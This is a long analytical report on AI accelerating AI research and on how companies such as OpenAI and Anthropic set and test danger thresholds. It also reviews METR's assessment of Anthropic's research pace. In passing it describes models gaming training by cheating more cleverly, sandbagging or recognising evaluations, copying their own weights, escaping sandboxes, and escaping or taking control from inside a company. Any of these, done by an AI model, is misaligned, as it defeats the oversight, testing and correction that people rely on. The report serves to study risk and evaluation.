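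Capability is measured here in points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. That gain would therefore have to multiply research effort by 2.7 as well, or by about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI speeds up engineers by a further 9% for each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which is equivalent to 9% per point compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up, so the true figure is probably below 9%.

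They concluded that the loop could not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is consistent with that conclusion, because Anthropic also has more computing power and staff than before.

Cotra's higher estimate would not clearly change their conclusion. A tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points would be about 15% a point, right at the cutoff. But Anthropic's staff were using newer and more capable models by then, so the gain would be spread over more points and be smaller for each. Labour is also only part of research effort, and if it makes up half, as she assumes, the figure is about 7% a point at most. This is an average since early 2025, however, and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones.

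### The 22-author paper and later evidence

In the same month, 22 researchers warned governments in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) to prepare for the loop. The 22 include Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft who signed in a personal capacity. According to GovAI's summary of the same title, only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

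According to 董静's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton and his co-authors cite central estimates of r, a measure of returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If similar returns continued after full automation, AI might progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

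METR's November report further worried several people who were already concerned about automated AI research. Cotra considers it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now thinks the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. Zvi also shifted towards expecting faster progress, but he worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

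Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues seem to have published new estimates since then. Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, but that doesn't show they have changed their view of the loop. Outsiders also have little evidence to assess, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much".

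### Why the loop might stall

AI may speed up only part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process takes half the computing power, making one of them a thousand times as efficient doesn't quite double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

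Other shortages could have the same effect. Much past progress may have come from better data, which could become harder to find. The economy may not grow fast enough to pay for the computers the research needs. Local opposition may also block new data centres, as it did in the first three months of 2026, when it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects.

In METR's 2025 survey, the median expert put the chance that growth in "effective compute" would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic's apparent doubling of speed makes those forecasts look somewhat low, although it uses a different measure and comes from one company.

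Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that automating AI research might only speed up progress within the familiar kind of AI, which may matter less than many people in the industry believe.

The best evidence against an early stall is that METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The loop may well stall eventually, as sceptics argue, but this would prevent loss of control only if it happened before AI reached the danger threshold.

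### How far the loop would have to run

The condition that r is above 1 describes how the speed of progress changes, not how much capability a takeover requires. Suppose that AI has just automated all AI research, its software takes one month to double, and the danger threshold is a certain number of doublings higher. The table shows how long AI would take to reach the threshold for two values of r that Eth and Davidson use as examples.

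| Doublings needed to reach the danger threshold | r = 0.7 (slowing) | r = 3 (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 2.0 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 2.7 months |

A loop that is slowing down could still reach a nearby threshold within months. If the loop is accelerating strongly, AI passes all three candidate thresholds within about three weeks of one another, so the threshold's location has little effect on when AI crosses it. The location would still matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to start the loop. The threshold could also lie below full automation, in which case AI would cross it before the point where this calculation starts.

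Counting doublings also means assuming that all abilities improve together. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are likely to accelerate first, along with other work that is easy to check, such as software development and mathematics. Hacking would probably benefit too, but long-term planning might not, because it is harder to practise. AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research while still lacking an ability it would need to take control.

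### From faster progress to lost control

Chan and colleagues also distinguish acceleration from loss of control. InfoCom reports that they list three dangers of an intelligence explosion: capabilities might outpace society's ability to adapt, a lead in AI might concentrate power in one company or country, and people might lose oversight of automated research, with the result that very powerful systems permanently escape human control.

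The most direct link between acceleration and loss of control is the shrinking time for safety checks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round of AI-assisted development leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. If progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety test as it now does in two and a half years.

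Governments would have the same problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). People would then have to rely on AI to review other AI systems, and those systems might hide what they were doing. Dawn Song, one of the 22 researchers, said that people already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents (정, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, 2026).

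People can use AI to check AI and still be in control. The danger is that the checker and the system it checks may have similar faults, especially if they were trained in similar ways.

Such faults could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. Such a model might help design its successor's training and tests.

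Suppose that in each generation of models, people have a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw that then spreads to later models. Over ten generations, they would have a 40% chance of missing at least one. That chance would be the same whether the ten generations took ten months or twenty years, if people checked equally well. But if haste doubled the chance of missing a flaw in each generation, to 10%, the total would rise to 65%.

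Automating research might also lower the danger threshold. AI systems that do a company's research need access to its code and computers, and they may help train their successors. They could then take control from inside the company with less capability than they would need from outside. Cotra described this route after the Hugging Face incident.

There is a reasonable case that people can supervise fast progress. The Indian Express reports that humans still control the research at Anthropic, and that most of the speed-up comes from using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. AI could also speed up safety research and testing. People can also choose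 a slower pace. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could design policies to keep progress steady when it would otherwise accelerate.

But close supervision may be incompatible with very fast research. In 2025, METR doubted that AI could soon make researchers ten times faster, because researchers would have to skip most of their detailed checks of AI-written code. If Cotra's uncertain estimate is right, research labour at Anthropic is already about ten times as fast. That would mean either that checking takes much less time than METR expected, so people may be able to supervise even faster progress, or that researchers are checking less. In the second case, they have begun to give up control for speed, perhaps long before any AI system is able to take control.

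## Why are danger thresholds hard to turn into tests?

AI companies set thresholds for research automation, hacking and other abilities in their safety policies, and have to decide whether each new model has reached one. They start from an outcome they fear and build a threat model, which describes how it could happen. Then they pick an ability the AI would need and choose tasks that stand in for that ability. They score the model on the tasks, and somebody judges whether the results mean it has reached the threshold.

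At each step in turning a danger threshold into a test, the company replaces something it cares about with something easier to observe, so even an exact final score may be poor evidence about irreversible loss of control.

### From a feared catastrophe to a score of 100%

OpenAI has applied its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, to a real model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

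In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The table shows the steps in that decision, from the outcome to the verdict, using the evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Step | What OpenAI used | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Permanent loss of control without mass casualties or great expense |
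| Threat model | Someone uses the model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself | Slower routes, such as growing dependence on AI |
| Capability | New attacks on many hardened systems without human help | How well defenders would respond |
| Task | Known flaws, then 20 recent flaws in browser software, then a hardened browser and operating system | Most other critical systems |
| Result | 100% on the first benchmark | How much harder a task the model could have done |
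| Judgement | Critical | How close the decision was |

Loss of control is itself hard to define. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions assume AI more intelligent than people and others assume superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which is too vague to turn into a test. Stix and colleagues set no capability thresholds because too little is known about the abilities and tendencies involved.

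Their argument is strong against a single threshold for loss of control, but weaker against a threshold for one route to it. A company can describe a particular route in detail and test for the ability that route requires, as OpenAI did with hacking, but it learns little about the other routes.

OpenAI's threat model for High, the level below Critical, comes closer to loss of control. It includes a model that can evade its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. OpenAI could then be unable to track the model's other risks. But in this scenario the model would also need long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and OpenAI has no threshold for that ability.

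OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five conditions, including that OpenAI can measure them. Long-range autonomy and self-replication did not qualify, because OpenAI thought their threat models were not mature enough. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to limiting the framework to specific, measurable dangers. He has a point, because being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller. But OpenAI couldn't tell when a model had reached a threshold it had no test for.

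The wording of the Critical threshold also leaves room for disagreement. Two testers could agree that a model broke into three of ten hardened systems but disagree about whether that counts as "many", and therefore about whether the model had reached the threshold.

The tasks were again narrower than the threshold, which concerns attacks built from unknown flaws. OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws.

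Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Against the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

This evidence is much closer to the threshold than the benchmark score, and OpenAI was probably right to call Astra Critical. But that verdict was a judgment rather than the result of a formula. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The verdict also covers only how well Astra can hack. None of these tests addressed whether Astra could keep control of the systems it broke into while people tried to take them back.

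### Outcomes, workers and tasks

The published thresholds differ in what a company would have to observe. Some describe an outcome, some compare AI with human workers, and some describe a task. The table compares the wording of OpenAI's thresholds, the EU code of practice, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Policy | Subject | Wording | Basis |
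|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | New attacks on "hardened" systems | Task |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | Like giving each researcher a good "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Human workers |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Human workers or outcome |
| Google | Research acceleration | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Outcome |
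| Google | Research automation | Can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" at similar cost | Human workers |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Outcome that testers cannot exclude |
| EU code | Loss of control | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Outcome, with no level of capability |

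Thresholds based on outcomes are closest to what people fear, but they give the least warning. A model reaches Google's acceleration threshold only once it "has been used" to speed up AI development. OpenAI calls its own version a lagging indicator. OpenAI reaches it only if the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. After three months, it would already have built about three more generations, which would have taken over a year at the 2024 pace.

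Comparisons with workers can give earlier warning, but they depend heavily on exact wording. Read literally, Google's automation threshold requires a model that can replace any team working on AI capabilities. If Google had 50 such teams and a model could replace 49 of them, the model would fall short of the threshold even though it could speed up research enormously. OpenAI compares its researchers with their own 2024 baseline, which stays fixed, but nobody can go back to 2024 and measure how productive they were.

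Tasks are the easiest to test in advance, but they have the weakest connection to the outcome. The EU code avoids the choice by asking developers to define measurable levels of risk themselves, so a regulator has to consult the company's wording to find out where a threshold lies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's AI law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

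Google revised its thresholds in April 2026, adding "tracked" levels for significant risks that fall short of severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review, welcomes the addition. The stealth threshold in the table is one of these levels, and it is the most direct attempt by either company to specify when a model might begin to escape human control.

OpenAI has been slower to update its framework. In 2025 it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. But according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it was still applying the April 2025 version in late October.

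### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a more principled way to choose a level in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, stated as the probability of a harm of a given severity. It would then work backwards to the capability at which a model would exceed that risk. This would let people debate the acceptable risk openly, instead of arguing about what counts as "many" or "hardened".

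Suppose people will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a given model takes permanent control. That risk is the probability that the model is able to do it, multiplied by the probability that it would try if it could. If a capable model would try 0.5% of the time, its developer can accept up to a 2% chance that the model is capable, but if it would try 80% of the time, the developer can accept only a 1 in 8,000 chance.

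Those two propensities come from the weight-copying experiment with Claude 3 Opus. The company would also need a test score that corresponded to a 2% or a 1 in 8,000 chance that the model is capable, and no existing test has such a score.

Koessler and her co-authors recognise that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those. This doesn't make the underlying assumptions more certain, but it is still an improvement because a company has to write them down, and a critic who thinks that 0.5% is too low can redo the calculation. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but not on the probability of it that it will accept, requiring only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

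### What a failed test shows

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or instructions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. They also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast future capabilities or assess the risks of autonomous AI.

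If they are right, tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold but can never fully rule this out, as a company needs to do before releasing the model. OpenAI largely agrees, describing any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures on tests can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a failure can be fairly informative if the testers are good at eliciting the ability. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. If their methods would reveal it 90% of the time when the model had it, a failure lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

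OpenAI tries to get close to the first case by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best tools available. Google points out that attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to put in much more effort than Google does. So it also uses data on its own research progress, which avoids some of the problems of artificial tests but shows an acceleration only after it has begun.

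Small tests add statistical uncertainty. If a model fails 20 out of 20 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Even a 1% success rate might be enough for a system that can keep trying. Over 500 attempts, such a system would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, as long as nobody stopped it after the early failures.

Tests also saturate. When a model gets everything right, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. A model that could barely complete the hardest task on ExploitBench would get the same 100% as one that could complete tasks ten times as hard. Testers then have to build a harder test while the company is deciding what to do with the model, as OpenAI did in August.

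Harder tests usually need longer tasks, which are still scarce and expensive to make. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take a skilled person a month would use five years of expert labour before any model was tested. Evaluators could estimate the times instead, but then they would be less sure what a model's success meant.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that during an experimental OpenAI training run, a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 2% of the time at first and 20.6% of the time later. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that knows it is being tested might behave unusually well or hide an ability, but it might also do its best, so recognition alone doesn't make a score wrong.

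Under OpenAI's framework, testers who suspect a model of hiding an ability should either find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. The second option raises Barnett and Thiergart's problem, because the test results don't supply an upper bound and somebody has to choose one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection in adversarial tests.

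### "We cannot rule out"

When tests can't show that a model is below a threshold, a company can say that it doesn't know whether the model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

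OpenAI acted before it was sure whether Astra met the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. By 18 August it was also holding back its largest planned training run. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

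"Cannot rule out" describes the testers' knowledge rather than the model's abilities. A model can enter this category because it has improved, or because the testers have lost confidence in their tests. This works well as a reason for caution, since ignorance leads to more protection. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker safeguards.

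Whether a company can rule out that a model is above a danger threshold depends on how much doubt the company accepts. If testers think there is a 3% chance that the model is above the threshold, a company that ignores chances below 5% will rule it out, and one that ignores only chances below 1% will not. Neither OpenAI nor Google specifies a cutoff. A company under commercial pressure could therefore start accepting more doubt without changing the wording of its policy.

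The phrase also left it unclear which rules applied in August. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already criticized the company for not working out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. While the Critical rating was only a possibility, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. By then it considered its new safeguards good enough, so the rule never led to a complete halt.

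Once a company can't rule out a danger in one model, it usually can't rule it out in more capable ones either, so "can't rule out" no longer distinguishes between them. The top level of a scale has the same problem. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical cyber threshold. Help Net Security reports that it costs half as much as the previous Terra model and that OpenAI suggests using it to copy invoices into accounting software. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so a future model that could seize and hold thousands of networks would get the same label as Terra.

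### Are vague thresholds better?

There is a serious case for keeping thresholds vague. Once a company ties a decision to a precise score, its staff have a reason to keep the score below the line, and a test that was hard for AI models when the company chose it may be easy for them a year later. A vague threshold leaves people free to use their judgement and consider everything they know, including faults in the test.

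Astra's ExploitBench score supports this. If OpenAI had decided in advance that a score of 90% meant Critical, it would have had to give that rating to a model that had merely memorised published flaws, and withhold it from one that could find new flaws but scored badly for some technical reason. Because OpenAI had not committed to a cutoff, it could treat a perfect score as suspicious and look for better evidence.

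Relying on judgement is harder to defend when the people judging have something to gain. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity in February. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not implemented the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown.

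The document could support either side. OpenAI uses the phrase when describing the risk, but the neighbouring list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI also doesn't say how long a model must work alone before its autonomy counts as long-range. In July, the agents in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked alone for days, which Fortune said would seem to qualify.

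OpenAI's judgement therefore led it to take burdensome precautions with Astra but to adopt a more convenient reading with GPT-5.3-Codex. Two cases are too few to show which is typical, but they do show that outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. The newsletter on Google's framework similarly criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

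A company could keep most of the benefits of expert judgement by letting experts add caution but not remove it. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. But its advisory group weighs those scores alongside other evidence and can overrule them in either direction. Suppose a fixed score and a panel of experts would each independently catch 80% of dangerous models. The company would catch 96% of them if either one could trigger safeguards, but only 64% if both had to agree.

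Under the stricter rule, the company would add unnecessary safeguards to 19% of safe models if each method wrongly flags 10% of them, compared with 1% if both methods had to agree. The experts would also see the test scores, so the two methods wouldn't be fully independent and the gain from using both would be smaller. Even so, staff who wanted to avoid safeguards would have to both game the test and persuade the panel.

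In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a more precise measure that all companies could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

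Perplexity avoids some problems with tests. Developers can calculate it from a model's predictions without designing a month-long task, and it can show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Contamination can still distort it, since a model predicts the test text better if it has trained on it. More importantly, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hack or plan, depending on their later training and the tools they have.

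OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and accepts that applying any shared standard will take some judgement. Companies that adopted the proposal could compare their models much more precisely than they do now, but they would still have to choose which perplexity marks the first threshold.

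## What happened when Anthropic reached its own research threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for research automation, which concerns AI helping to double the pace at which AI improves. By then, a team from METR had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and experts still disagreed about whether the pace had doubled.

### From one junior researcher to a doubled pace

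Anthropic set the threshold in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. A model could reach it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year.

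In March 2025 Anthropic made these two separate levels so that it could attach different safeguards to each. The current policy no longer refers to the junior researcher, as Zinner (2026) shows when describing the policy's two routes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

| Version | Replacing people | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | One entry-level remote researcher | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
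| March 2025 | The same, as a lower level | The same, as a higher level |
| In force in November 2026 | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost | Two years of "baseline" progress in one, with AI plausibly behind a substantial part of the doubling |

A model might replace a junior researcher long before it could replace everyone, so Anthropic became likely to meet the doubling part of the threshold first. Anthropic also changed the baseline for the doubling, and now compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

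Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. But under the square-root rule used earlier for labour and experiments, doubling research labour makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress and growing computing power for the rest, the overall pace rises by only about 20%.

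### METR's objections to the February report

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough. In a February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument and found that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the case depended on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

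METR's most important objection was that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A survey could correctly show that the model could not replace anybody and still miss this danger. The doubling threshold in the current policy covers it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, since the public sees little of the research inside AI companies. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the support for the conclusion inadequate.

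### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to a blog post about the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but with noticeably less conviction than before, and its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

The remaining indicators concerned the company's pace. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

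Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of its Risk Report, but Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. Anthropic did invite METR to examine the section on automated research, and METR read both versions. Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an early-warning threshold.

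METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. At that pace, two years of progress takes less than a week longer than at exactly 2. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

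Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. But readers of the public version couldn't know that Anthropic considered a crossing plausible. A week earlier, OpenAI had put stricter controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had similar doubts about its own threshold but did not designate any model as exceeding it.

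### Eleven weeks with the internal data

METR also investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing by the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training, internal surveys and company forecasts, and conducted about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. They published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

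METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| AECI trend | 1.9 times | None; this is the central estimate |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | Errors in each model's score |
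| Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Choice of statistical model |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise | All the evidence METR saw |

If the confidence interval is treated as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled (a value above 2). But the interval leaves out uncertainty about which models to count. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the data were not enough to tell whether the pace had doubled.

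METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this share.

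METR also said its overall estimate could be too low if it had given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The estimate could be too high because AECI consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly before the acceleration. METR's team was not unanimous on the final judgement.

Outsiders can do little to resolve these disagreements. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

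His second reason is good if faster AI research is dangerous, but it doesn't justify withholding the details from officials who would keep them secret. Zvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report. Until someone else obtains it, the public has to take METR's word for much of it, which METR itself considers far from ideal.

### Twice as fast as what?

METR compared Anthropic's pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy uses different baselines, so METR's figure of 1.9 isn't directly comparable to the policy's figure of 2. For example, if Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without significant AI help was 20% above METR's average, the new pace would be only about 1.6 times that fastest pace.

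It is also uncertain how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The table estimates this pace by removing AI's share of the acceleration. If that share was 80%, the other 20% came from causes such as hiring, which might have sped up the company anyway.

| Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 | Estimated pace without AI's share | Actual pace divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
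| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 1.40 times | 2.1 |

Measured this way, Anthropic's pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate before AI alone had doubled it. METR's central estimate is well below that, although its range extends above it. The calculation is rough because it treats the causes of the speedup as separate, even though new staff may be productive partly because they use AI.

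Cotra concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who separated out the effect of hiring could conclude the opposite from the same figures. The threshold included a number, but people still had to interpret it by choosing what to compare the pace with.

### The November filings

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed the prospectus that American law requires, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and then amended it twice in two weeks. Zinner compared the versions and the system card for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

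| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to identify an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
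| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The system card is compatible with Anthropic's determination because the card concerns one model, while Anthropic based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy permits a determination based on expectations, since it applies when Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling.

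There is a good reason to act on expectations, since benchmark trends are lagging indicators and Anthropic had already missed one acceleration until afterwards.

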